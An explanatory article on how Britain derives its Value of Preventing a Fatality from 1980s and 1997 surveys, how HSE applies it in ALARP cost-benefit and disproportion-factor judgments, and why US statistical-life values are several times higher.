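# The UK Value of Preventing a Fatality, ALARP judgments and tolerable risk from AI

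## What does the Value of Preventing a Fatality measure, and how was the British figure derived?

The Value of Preventing a Fatality (VPF) is the sum British public bodies assign to a safety measure that should, on average, prevent one death. The Department for Transport (DfT) uses it to weigh the safety benefits of road and rail schemes against their costs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses a figure of this kind to judge whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than the benefit they bring.

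The fatality in the VPF is a statistical one, since nobody can know in advance whom a new crash barrier will save, or whether it will save anyone. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain the idea with a group of 100,000 people and a measure that lowers each person's risk of dying on the road in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The measure may prevent no deaths, one or several, but the expected number is exactly one, which is called one statistical fatality. If members of the group would pay an average of £20 each for the measure, the VPF would be their combined £2 million. They have put a price on a very small change in risk, not on anyone's life. American agencies call the same quantity the value of a statistical life (VSL).

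The £20 is a person's willingness to pay, the most he or she would give up for a stated reduction in risk. It depends on the person's marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which he or she trades money against a very small change in the risk of death. If person i has the rate mᵢ, he or she will pay mᵢ × 1/n for a risk reduction of 1/n. Giving that reduction to n people prevents one statistical fatality. The group's total willingness to pay is the sum of all the mᵢ, divided by n, which is the mean of the individual rates. So the VPF equals the mean marginal rate of substitution of the people affected. In the example, the mean rate is £20 divided by 0.00001, or £2 million again.

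Under this definition, the rate applies only to small changes in risk. Someone with a rate of £2 million has not agreed to die for that sum, and probably could not raise it to escape certain death. The definition also requires an arithmetic mean, which a few very high individual values can raise substantially, and this caused considerable problems in 1997.

### From lost output to willingness to pay

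British officials began by counting lost production. In the 1950s the economist Reynolds estimated the cost of a road death at £2,000 in 1952 prices. This was the victim's future output minus future consumption, plus damage, medical and administrative costs. Under that method, preventing a pensioner's death could have a negative value, because pensioners consume more than they produce. Dawson, who updated the estimates for the Road Research Laboratory, therefore added a minimum of £5,000 for pain, grief and suffering in 1967, and stopped deducting consumption in 1971.

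Several economists, including Thomas Schelling and Jones-Lee, had meanwhile objected to the whole approach. They argued that people want safety mainly because they do not want to be killed or hurt, and hardly at all to protect national output, so a public body that claims to act on people's preferences should find out what they would give up for safety. Officials largely accepted this in principle by the early 1970s, and a government committee under Sir George Leitch endorsed it in 1977, but officials still had no figure based on those preferences.

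The Department tested questions on 120 people in Newcastle in 1980 and then paid for a national survey, which produced 1,103 usable questionnaires in June and July 1982. Some members of its steering group doubted that the public could handle trade-offs between money and risk, which was one reason for interviewing people face to face. The interviewers asked how much extra respondents would pay for a safer coach on a foreign journey. The ordinary coach carried a risk of death of 8 in 100,000, and the safer one cut that by 4 or 7 in 100,000. They also asked about a car safety feature that would cut a yearly risk of death of 10 in 100,000 by 2 or 5 in 100,000. Depending on the question, the answers implied a mean value per death prevented of £1.21 million to £2.21 million in 1982 prices, and a median of £500,000 to £1.24 million. The Department's output-based value at the time was about £140,000.

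Even the lowest of these results implied a large increase, but the answers were seriously flawed by what economists call scope insensitivity. Excluding people who answered zero, over a third of the sample offered the same amount for the smaller and the larger risk reduction in both questions. If someone would pay £20 for the car feature whether it removed 2 or 5 in 100,000 of risk, the first answer implies a value of £1 million per prevented fatality and the second £400,000. Such a person may well care about safety, but the interview does not show which figure, if either, reflects how they would trade money for reduced risk.

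After five years of discussion, the Department asked one of its own economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the evidence. Dalvi worked from the survey medians, which gave about £890,000 in 1985 prices once direct economic costs were included, but recommended £500,000 in 1987 prices. This was partly because of doubts about the survey, but mainly because a value near £890,000 would have upset the balance in road appraisal between saving lives and saving time. It would, Dalvi wrote, "relatively downgrade the priority given to faster traffic movement". In 1988 the Department adopted the deliberately cautious £500,000 as the first British VPF based on willingness to pay, replacing the previous figure of £283,000. According to the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), a consultation had shown strong support for the new figure.

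### The 1997 study

Answers remained insensitive to the size of the risk reduction even with better interviewing. In a 1991 survey on non-fatal injuries, respondents offered only about 20% more, on average, for a risk reduction three times as large. HSE, the Treasury, the Home Office and the transport department commissioned a pilot in 1995 in which people discussed the issues in small groups before and after their interviews, but the insensitivity persisted. It became slightly worse when the researchers asked people to value preventing a given number of local deaths and injuries instead of a change in their own risk.

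The researchers concluded that they should stop asking people to trade money directly against small changes in the risk of death. In late 1997 they interviewed 167 people in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor using what they called a chained approach, which uses a non-fatal injury as an intermediate step between money and death. Members of the team conducted the interviews themselves because pilot work had shown that respondents needed well-informed answers to their questions. This and the budget kept the sample small.

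The intermediate step was a road injury, labelled X, that involved two weeks in hospital with slight to moderate pain, then some discomfort and restriction that gradually eased, and a return to normal health after 18 months. In the first part of the interview, respondents treated this injury as certain and gave the most they would pay for a complete cure (£5,258 on average) and the least they would accept as compensation for suffering it (£33,746 on average).

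A person's marginal rate of substitution for the risk of injury X, written m_X, lies between the amount they would pay for a cure and the amount they would ask in compensation. Paying for a cure makes the person poorer, so each further pound is worth more to them and the payment understates m_X. Compensation makes them richer, so the amount they ask overstates it. The exact value of m_X depends on the mathematical form assumed for the utility of money. If a person asks four times as much in compensation as they would pay for a cure, m_X is 1.85 times the payment under a logarithmic form and 1.60 times under a homogeneous form. The calculation also assumes that the injury is too mild to change how useful money is to the person.

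The second part of the interview compared injury X with death. Respondents had to imagine that they had been hurt in a crash and would die without treatment, and that doctors could offer two treatments. Treatment A leads to injury X if it works, but carries a 1 in 1,000 probability of death. Treatment B restores normal health within three or four days if it works, but carries a higher probability of death, p. Respondents sorted cards showing values of p from 1 in 1,000 to 500 in 1,000 into three piles, according to whether they would choose B, would not choose it, or were unsure. The interviewer then used the unsure pile to find the value of p at which the two treatments seemed equally good to each respondent. The mean of these values was 0.041 and the median was 0.012.

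That indifference point gives the badness of death relative to the injury. Let a be the loss of utility from injury X and d the loss from death. Treatment A has an expected loss of 0.999a + 0.001d and treatment B an expected loss of pd. Setting them equal gives d/a = 0.999/(p − 0.001). A person's rates for injury and for death stand in the same proportion, so

m_D = m_X × (1 − 0.001) / (p − 0.001),

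where m_D is the person's marginal rate of substitution of money for risk of death, the quantity whose mean is the VPF.

The researchers worked out m_D for each respondent and averaged the results. This gave more than ten times the figure produced by putting the average answers into the formula. That lower figure is £262,637, which comes from multiplying an m_X of £10,516 (roughly twice the mean payment) by 24.975 (the multiplier for a mean p of 0.041).

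Most of the gap comes from having p in the denominator. For example, two people might both have an m_X of £10,000, but one would accept a probability of death of 0.080 for the better treatment and the other only 0.002. Their average p is 0.041, as in the survey, which would give an m_D of £250,000. But their individual values of m_D are about £126,000 and £9.99 million, with a mean of about £5 million. Very cautious people have very large multipliers, and the low multipliers of people who accept more risk don't offset them. Jones-Lee and Spackman think a second effect is likely to add to the gap. People who would pay a lot to avoid the injury would probably also accept little risk of death to cure it, so high values of m_X tend to go with high multipliers.

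The VPF is by definition a mean of individual rates, so averaging the individual values was the right procedure, but it also made the result depend heavily on a few respondents.

| Assumed utility of money | Mean, untrimmed | Mean, two outliers removed | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | £2.98 million | £1.26 million | £460,000 |
| Homogeneous | £2.74 million | £1.03 million | £370,000 |

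All of these figures are in 1997 prices and cover willingness to pay alone. One of the two outliers had an m_D above £235 million and the other above £15 million. At most 151 people remained in the average, so the larger outlier alone adds about £1.6 million to the mean, more than half of the highest figure in the table. The researchers' decision to remove it is understandable, but excluding the two interviews changed the result far more than the choice between utility functions did.

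They had already left 16 other people out of both the trimmed and untrimmed means. These respondents would accept no added risk of death to have the better treatment. Taken literally, their answers imply an infinite m_D, and a single infinite value makes the mean infinite. They had to be left out to get a finite mean, but this removed about a tenth of the sample, the people who had expressed the strongest aversion to the risk. The medians include them, since a median can be calculated knowing only that their values are high.

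The study also tested whether respondents' answers were consistent, and they were not. Respondents put a money value on a milder injury, W, with two or three days in hospital and full recovery in three to four months. They then considered a treatment for W that would leave them with injury X if it failed. Linking these answers to the earlier gamble between X and death gave a second estimate of m_D for the same people by a longer route. If their preferences had been coherent, the two estimates would have been about equal. The longer route gave untrimmed means around eight times as high, which puts them above £20 million. With 15 high outliers removed, its means were still 60 to 70% higher, and its medians were about double.

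Jones-Lee and Spackman call the gap between the two estimates disappointing but not "grossly unreasonable" once the outliers are removed. They trust the shorter route more because errors multiply with each added link. That is a fair reason to prefer a route with one link fewer, but a weaker defence of the shorter route itself, which also multiplies errors across its links. Bringing the two estimates that close meant discarding 15 answers from one and two from the other.

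With two further utility functions included, the trimmed means ranged from £0.92 million to £1.55 million. After adding about £65,000 for lost net output and medical costs, the researchers judged that these supported a VPF between £1.0 million and £1.6 million. The medians, with the same addition, implied about £0.5 million. The researchers advised the Department to rely on the trimmed means but also take account of the medians, and said that any figure from £0.75 million to £1.25 million would fit the findings. That range was a judgment, not the result of a formula, and it was a compromise between the mean, which the theory requires, and the median, which a few extreme answers cannot distort.

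The Department chose the midpoint, £1 million. This was only about 10% above the value it was already using, so a radically different method had roughly confirmed a figure that came from Dalvi's cautious choice in 1988. The same 167 interviews could also have supported half the figure, or nearly three times as much.

### Components, uprating and current values

The VPF has three components: willingness to pay, lost net output, and medical and ambulance costs. Net output is what the person would have produced minus what they would have consumed, so it represents the loss to everyone else. The VPF does not count the person's own consumption separately, because people presumably consider it when deciding what their survival is worth to them.

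Official tables break the total down in a different and misleading way. When the government announced the new value, a written answer in Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament, divided the £1,047,240 (in June 1998 prices) into £360,000 of lost output, £620 of medical and ambulance costs and £686,620 of "human costs". The lost output is gross, meaning that it includes what the victim would have consumed. To keep the total correct, the Department subtracts that consumption from willingness to pay and calls the remainder human costs. Readers of the table would naturally overestimate lost production, taking it to be a third of the VPF.

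Adding consumption back to the human costs gives the original willingness to pay. For 2010 the Department published a total of £1,653,687, including £568,477 of lost output and £1,084,230 of human costs. It takes net output to be 20.25% of gross output, so consumption is about £453,000 and willingness to pay is about £1.54 million, or 93% of the total. The true share may be higher. Jones-Lee and Spackman doubt the 20.25% figure and suspect that the real net loss is close to zero, since road victims are 42 years old on average and would have had a retirement ahead of them.

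The Department raises the VPF every year in line with prices and real income per head. It assumes an income elasticity of one, so a 1% rise in real income per head raises the real value of the VPF by 1%. These increases had brought the figure to £1.14 million in 2000 prices when a minister told Parliament that the Department used it for rail as well as roads (Hansard, 2002). The underlying evidence has not changed. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* describes the willingness-to-pay method as unchanged since 1997 and the lost-output method as unchanged since 1993.

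HSE publishes its own values for work accidents. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated on 13 November 2026, puts the human cost of a fatal injury at £1,694,000 and the financial cost at £570,000, a total of £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The financial cost covers net lost income, employers' costs of recruiting and reorganising, insurance, health care, and legal and administrative work. These headings differ from the Department's, so comparing the parts one by one makes little sense. HSE warns of considerable uncertainty in the estimates and advises analysts to test whether their conclusions still hold if the values change.

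Transport Scotland's *Table 9* gives a British average of £2,411,659 per person killed on the roads, in 2023 prices. This is about 7% higher than the £2,250,876 in the preceding edition, *Table 9a-b*, although no new interviews were conducted. The Department for Transport keeps the current series in table RAS4001 of its *Road safety statistics*, where the final figures now run to 2025. Planners take their values from the Department's *TAG data book* (2018), the reference file for its transport analysis guidance. In November 2026 the Department announced changes to the file's economic and demographic parameters and discount rates, for release in December.

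## How does the Health and Safety Executive use the figure in ALARP judgments?

British safety law rarely specifies how much an employer must spend. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires a duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk, to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk is insignificant in comparison.

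The duty holder therefore carries the burden of proof, and the comparison is weighted towards safety. A measure that costs £2 million and brings benefits of £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under *Edwards* the duty holder may still have to adopt it. The court added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count, but it did not say what ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors should decide this.

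### Limits on tolerable risk

Before comparing costs, HSE considers whether the risk is tolerable at all. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the unacceptable region rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the tolerable region may continue if it is ALARP. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are about as small as those people ignore in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further action there, although the duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

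HSE gives numerical boundaries only for risks of death:

| Boundary | Level of risk |
| --- | --- |
| Tolerability limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Tolerability limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Top of the broadly acceptable region, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Tolerability limit for an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year |

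The VPF does not set any of these limits. HSE took the limits for individuals from its earlier work on nuclear power stations, and says they reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control. The limit for large accidents is based on the risk at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

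HSE justifies its upper limits on grounds of equity, meaning that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection even if exposing them to more risk would be profitable. A cost-benefit test based only on the VPF can't guarantee that protection. At HSE's current appraisal value of £2,264,000 per death, a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death is valued at £2,264 a year. Many jobs produce far more than that, so the test would often allow workers to face more risk than the limit does.

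The limits for individuals rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 among workers in agriculture, forestry and related industries, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the workers' limit. HSE describes its figures as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. It warns that the large-accident limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

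Cost has some influence on where HSE sets its risk limits. It advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments near major chemical plants if the risk of death to a resident would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can be expensive.

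### Good practice and gross disproportion

Most ALARP judgments do not involve the VPF. HSE expects a duty holder to follow relevant good practice, meaning the standards HSE recognises as satisfying the law, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when someone uses the machine for only a few minutes. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, comparison with good practice is enough in most situations. Calculation becomes useful where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit, for example with a new technology or an unusual combination of hazards.

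The duty holder then has to look for further measures and either adopt each one or show why it is not reasonably practicable. Common sense is often enough to decide. Where it isn't, the duty holder can divide the cost of a measure by the number of statistical fatalities it should prevent, which gives the cost of preventing a fatality. The duty holder then divides that figure by the VPF, and may reject the measure only if the result exceeds the disproportion factor, the ratio above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate in that case.

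Suppose a measure costs £500,000 and is expected to prevent 0.1 deaths over its lifetime. It costs £5 million per death prevented, or about 2.2 times HSE's current value. The duty holder must adopt it if the disproportion factor is 3, but can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate if the factor is 2.

The result then depends on the factor, and HSE has no algorithm for choosing it. Inspectors of nuclear sites start from the factors HSE gave in the 1980s to the inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE document for inspectors of hazardous installations, set the factor at 1 or possibly 2 near the broadly acceptable region and at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable region. It left the factor for risks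 in between to professional judgment.

UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the trade association for British onshore pipeline operators, recommends a default disproportion factor of 10 for companies that have not established their own. Rushton, an HSE specialist inspector, said in a presentation to the same association, *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (2006), that the factor was rarely more than about 30.

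These differences matter more than the uncertainty in the VPF. At HSE's current value, a factor of 1 means spending up to about £2.3 million to prevent one statistical fatality, and a factor of 30 means up to about £68 million. The disproportion factor can therefore vary by a factor of 30, whereas the 1997 interviews left the VPF uncertain by a factor of perhaps six from bottom to top. The choice of disproportion factor rests mainly on regulators' judgment about how broadly to interpret a legal phrase.

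HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework (HSE, 2025).

### Counting the costs and benefits

HSE's draft *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) shows how inspectors should examine a duty holder's figures. The duty holder may count only its own costs, and only those necessary for the measure, including installation, operation, training, extra maintenance and production lost while the work is done. A company can't choose a deluxe version and then argue that it costs too much. It also can't count delayed production as lost. If an oil platform stops for safety work, the oil is still in the field, so the company may claim interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the value of the oil. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, because HSE wants the same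 standard for every duty holder.

The company must deduct any savings, such as lower operating costs or less expected damage to the plant, from the cost of the measure. Counting them as safety benefits instead would make a large difference. With a disproportion factor of 10, an extra £5,000 of safety benefit justifies up to £50,000 of additional spending, but a £5,000 saving on repairs justifies only £5,000. Some companies count avoided repair costs as a benefit, and HSE accepts this because the error favours safety.

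Benefits cover everyone whose risk falls, including workers and the public. In the 2004 draft, the minimum value was £1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one, all in 2003 figures. Two years later, Rushton used £1.3 million for a death but split serious injuries into permanently incapacitating ones, valued at £200,000, and others, valued at £20,000. The way an analyst classifies a serious injury can therefore change its value tenfold.

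Both sets of figures double the value for a death from cancer. HSE introduced this in 2001 because it believed people would pay more to avoid dying of cancer, though it was still planning research to check whether doubling was right.

Future costs and benefits need discounting because people generally prefer to receive benefits early and pay costs late. HSE recommends the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year for costs but uses 1.5% for safety benefits, because it expects the value people place on safety to grow by about 2% a year as real incomes rise. At these rates, a £1,000 cost in 25 years counts as £423 today, while a safety benefit worth £1,000 at today's values counts as £689. If incomes grew by only 1% a year, the rate for safety benefits would be 2.5%, and measures with distant benefits would look less worthwhile.

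A company that wants to reject a measure usually has to include a sensitivity analysis, which shows whether changing the assumptions changes the answer. This is especially important for major accidents, because they happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency precisely. HSE notes that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the company has not used the cautious end of that range, a ratio of costs to benefits that is above the disproportion factor but less than three times it is not compelling evidence against the measure.

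Even a sound cost-benefit analysis isn't enough on its own to show that a risk is ALARP. HSE won't accept it as a reason to run an intolerable risk, ignore a statutory duty or excuse poor engineering. Nor will HSE accept it as a reason to depart from good practice, unless the company shows that its alternative is at least as effective.

### The chemical plant example

The 2004 draft applies the method to a chemical plant where an explosion could cause 20 deaths, 40 major injuries and 200 minor injuries. The estimated chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will operate for 25 years. Anyone always within range has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed by the explosion. This risk is in the tolerable region, where the ALARP test applies.

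HSE multiplies the number of people harmed by the value of preventing each harm, the annual probability and the plant's lifetime:

| Harm | Calculation | Benefit of eliminating the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £550 |
| Total | | £8,200 |

HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. A company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

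The sum is small because the explosion has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over 25 years, which makes the expected number of deaths 0.005. HSE left out discounting for simplicity. Discounting at 1.5% a year, with benefits counted at the end of each year, would reduce the £8,200 to about £6,800.

Preventing the deaths would be worth more today: £11,320 at HSE's current VPF of £2,264,000, or £113,200 after multiplying by 10. UKOPA instead adjusts HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for retail price inflation and recommends a VPF of at least about £2.5 million, which would raise the benefit to £12,500 before multiplying by 10. The estimated frequency matters much more than either change, because if the explosion were ten times as likely, every figure in the table would be ten times as high.

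The number of people an accident could kill isn't enough to show that the cost of preventing it is proportionate, because the probability matters too. *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people, but gives no probability. If that explosion had the same probability and time span as the one at the chemical plant, removing the risk of those deaths would be worth £84,900 at the current value of preventing a fatality. The £1 million cost would be nearly 12 times the benefit, so it would fail the test at a factor of 10. Including injuries and avoided damage could change the result.

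Rushton estimated that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals. He described its effect on reducing risk only as "some limited improvement", followed by a question mark, and thought it might have been more useful for communicating about risk.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

The benefit calculation gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. Rushton worked through an accident that would kill two people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year over 20 years. That gives 0.004 expected deaths, and preventing them is worth about £5,000. The chemical plant explosion would kill ten times as many people but is ten times less likely. It gives 0.005 expected deaths, worth £6,250. The value per expected death is almost the same in both cases. HSE's 2001 guidance supported a higher VPF only for cancer.

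The number of people killed can still affect the decision through the disproportion factor. HSE expects duty holders to consider the severity of a major accident as well as the risk to each individual. In the chemical plant example, it suggested a factor of 10 because the consequences were serious, although the individual risk was well below the tolerability limit. If a smaller accident with the same individual risk had a factor of 3, the company would have to spend over three times as much per expected death to prevent the larger one. This has much the same effect as giving more weight to deaths in larger accidents, but leaves the size of the weight to judgment.

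HSE has been more cautious about building such a weight into its formulas. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, was for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations. It extended the limit for accidents killing 50 people to accidents of other sizes with an FN curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve had a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so doubling the number of deaths halved the tolerable frequency. The limit was once in 5,000 years for an accident killing 50 people and once in 10,000 years for one killing 100, both of which average 0.01 deaths a year. A slope of −2 would have weighted large accidents more heavily, lowering the limit for an accident killing 100 people to once in 20,000 years.

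HSE's assessors also had a measure of societal risk, the risk of many deaths in one event, that gave extra weight to larger accidents. The COMAH guidance told them to rely on expected deaths instead, because research had questioned the extra weighting. It also said that HSE did not enforce improvements justified only by societal risk. That policy seems to conflict with *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require an improvement if either made it reasonably practicable.

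The argument for extra weight is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths. HSE points out that people may find a danger unacceptable after a railway disaster even if the average risk to each passenger is low. Public reaction can also lead to stricter rules than a calculation would support. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities, despite their low historic death rate. But that case is weak evidence for giving extra weight to larger accidents, because only four people died and HSE attributed the response to the high standard of care that society expects from organisations working with young people.

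The VPF is based on people's own risk of death, which is a reason not to give extra weight to deaths in disasters, since a passenger's risk is the same whether or not others would die in the same crash. Extra weight can also lead to more deaths. If each death in a disaster counted as three, a regulator would prefer a measure that prevented one such death to an equally expensive measure that prevented two deaths in separate accidents.

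HSE already allows duty holders to count the avoided costs of evacuation, emergency services and decontamination, so the calculation can include some of the wider harm from a disaster without changing the value of preventing a death. Public fear and loss of trust are harder to value in money. The government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* favours values based on evidence and further studies of how those values should vary by context. A multiplier for deaths in large accidents would need evidence that people want to prevent those deaths more than others, even if doing so means saving fewer lives overall.

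## Why is the American figure several times higher, and is the British one too low?

American agencies value preventing a statistical fatality at nearly five times HSE's figure. The current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same figure. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, in 2025 prices, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

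At $1.30 to the pound, roughly the 2025 average, the two American central values are £10.9 million and £10.8 million. The first is 4.8 times HSE's £2,264,000, and even the bottom of the HHS range, £5.1 million, is more than twice HSE's figure. Converting by purchasing power would narrow the gap only slightly, since American prices are generally higher.

### The wage method

American estimates come mostly from differences in pay between riskier and safer jobs. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. For every 10,000 workers in the riskier job, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and can expect one extra death, so the implied VSL is $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists collect wages and death rates for large numbers of workers and use regression to separate the effect of risk from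 the effects of factors such as education, experience and region.

The method is attractive because it relies on choices people have made with their own money and safety at stake. But the extra pay for risk is small, so other factors can easily distort it. If $400 of the $1,000 compensates for noise or night shifts that the analyst failed to record, the VSL falls to $6 million. The method also assumes that workers know the risk. If they believe the added risk is only 1 in 20,000, they are accepting it at a rate of $20 million per death, and the method's estimate is half that.

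Union bargaining can also distort the estimates, because a union may win more for dangerous work than its members would have insisted on individually. Wages provide no evidence about children, pensioners or others outside paid work, and the people who mind danger least are probably the most likely to take dangerous jobs. Publication bias pushes estimates up, since researchers and journals tend to favour positive, statistically significant results. Some of these errors raise the estimates and others lower them, so no single correction deals with them all.

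Surveys can cover any group and any risk, but respondents don't have to pay what they promise, and many struggle with small probabilities. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 survey in China in which willingness to pay rose roughly in line with the risk reduction for only 42% of respondents. Neither method is clearly better, and *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2025), a journal article on the American guidance, proposes using both.

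### Accounting for the gap

Income explains part of the difference. American output per head is very roughly one and a half times Britain's, and both governments assume that the value of safety rises in proportion to income. On that assumption, income accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 to be explained.

How the 1997 British interview data were handled could explain most of the remaining difference. Removing two outliers cut the mean by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6, depending on the utility function, and the Department for Transport's choice of £1 million cut it by a further factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Both calculations include the £65,000 for lost net output and medical costs. Without these two steps, the VPF would have been about £3 million in 1997 prices. Tripling today's figure and then allowing for the difference in income would bring it close to the American one.

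That agreement may be a coincidence, because the untrimmed mean depended heavily on one respondent. The untrimmed mean from the longer route through the same interviews would be far above the American figure.

Nobody can say how much of the gap comes from using wages instead of interviews, because that would require reliable results from both methods for the same population. Chilton and colleagues found no suitable British data on actual behaviour, at least for valuing a year of life. The two countries' evidence also differs in age. HHS starts from a review of studies expressed at 2013 prices and incomes, while British officials uprate answers from 1997. Uprating for income doesn't account for any other change in attitudes to risk.

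### What each figure does in a decision

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025). They normally add the value of deaths prevented to a rule's other benefits and compare the total with its costs. ALARP instead requires a duty holder to spend more than the benefit, until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to it. At disproportion factors of 2 to 10, HSE's figure supports spending about £4.5 million to £22.6 million per death prevented, which spans the HHS range of £5.1 million to £16.5 million.

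For duty holders, multiplying the low British value by a large disproportion factor sometimes brings it level with the American one. The Department for Transport applies no such factor when it appraises road schemes, so a junction improvement costing £5 million per death prevented would, judged on safety benefits alone, fail in Britain and pass easily in the United States.

The disproportion factor also varies with the risk, while the VSL does not. A measure that costs £10 million per death prevented and has no other benefits would pass the American test at the central value. Under ALARP, the duty holder could refuse it at a factor of 3, which sets the limit at £6.8 million, but would have to adopt it at a factor of 10. The factor gives extra protection to people who already face high risks and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates those risks. A higher VPF would raise the limit for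 everyone by the same proportion, without changing who bears the burden of proof.

The legal history also counts against treating the factor as a correction for a low VPF. The Court of Appeal set the gross disproportion test in 1949, long before Britain had a value based on willingness to pay. If officials tripled the VPF, the test would still apply, and the most that HSE could expect a company to spend per death prevented would triple unless regulators lowered the factors.

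### American changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent American changes have affected the VSL less than they have affected which deaths agencies apply it to. The economist W. Kip Viscusi notes in *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions* that President Trump rescinded a revised version of Circular A-4, the government's guidance on regulatory analysis. HHS now cites the 2003 version but has continued to raise its VSL with prices and incomes.

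In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance from 2024 that set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult value, or $26 million, in sensitivity analyses. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Commission objected that the doubling relied on only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that it would halve the value of a person's safety on their 18th birthday. The Commission has gone back to one value for all ages. It also cites a median American VSL of about $7 million. That median comes from a review in 2000 prices, and inflation alone would raise it to about $13 million today, so it does not show that other agencies' figures are too high.

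The Environmental Protection Agency made a much larger change in January 2026, when it announced in its analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would no longer put a monetary value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). These had made up most or all of the monetised benefits of many air pollution rules. The agency argued that its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision", especially where it had used a national average benefit for each ton of pollution removed.

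In its turbine analysis, EPA estimated that the rule would save operators between $33.8 million and $87 million over eight years, mainly because it lets some efficient turbines emit more nitrogen oxides. The agency acknowledged that these emissions can harm health but gave the harm no monetary value, so only the savings appear in the totals. EPA said it would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits, Good Morning America reported. Planet Detroit quoted Viscusi, who helped develop the American method in the 1980s, as calling a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". Uncertainty is better handled by publishing a range, as HHS does for its VSL, than by leaving the number out of a calculation that includes the costs.

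### The dispute over the 1997 study

In Britain the argument has been about the VPF itself. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, and Geoffrey Vaughan published a series of papers in 2015 arguing that the 1997 interviews can't support any value. The researchers could estimate m_X, the rate for injury X, either directly or through the milder injury W. Thomas and Vaughan's main objection, in *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions* (2015), is that the two estimates were very different and barely correlated across respondents. They regard this as enough to invalidate the method.

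The original researchers had already reported that the two routes gave different averages. The lack of correlation is a more serious problem because it suggests that the interviews were not measuring stable individual preferences. Members of the 1997 team defended their work in Chilton, Covey and colleagues' *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'* (2015). According to their critics, they conceded a "definite and seemingly systematic divergence" between the estimates but did not accept that it ruled out the method. Thomas and Vaughan's rejoinder in the same journal, *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"* (2015), concluded that the defence was untenable.

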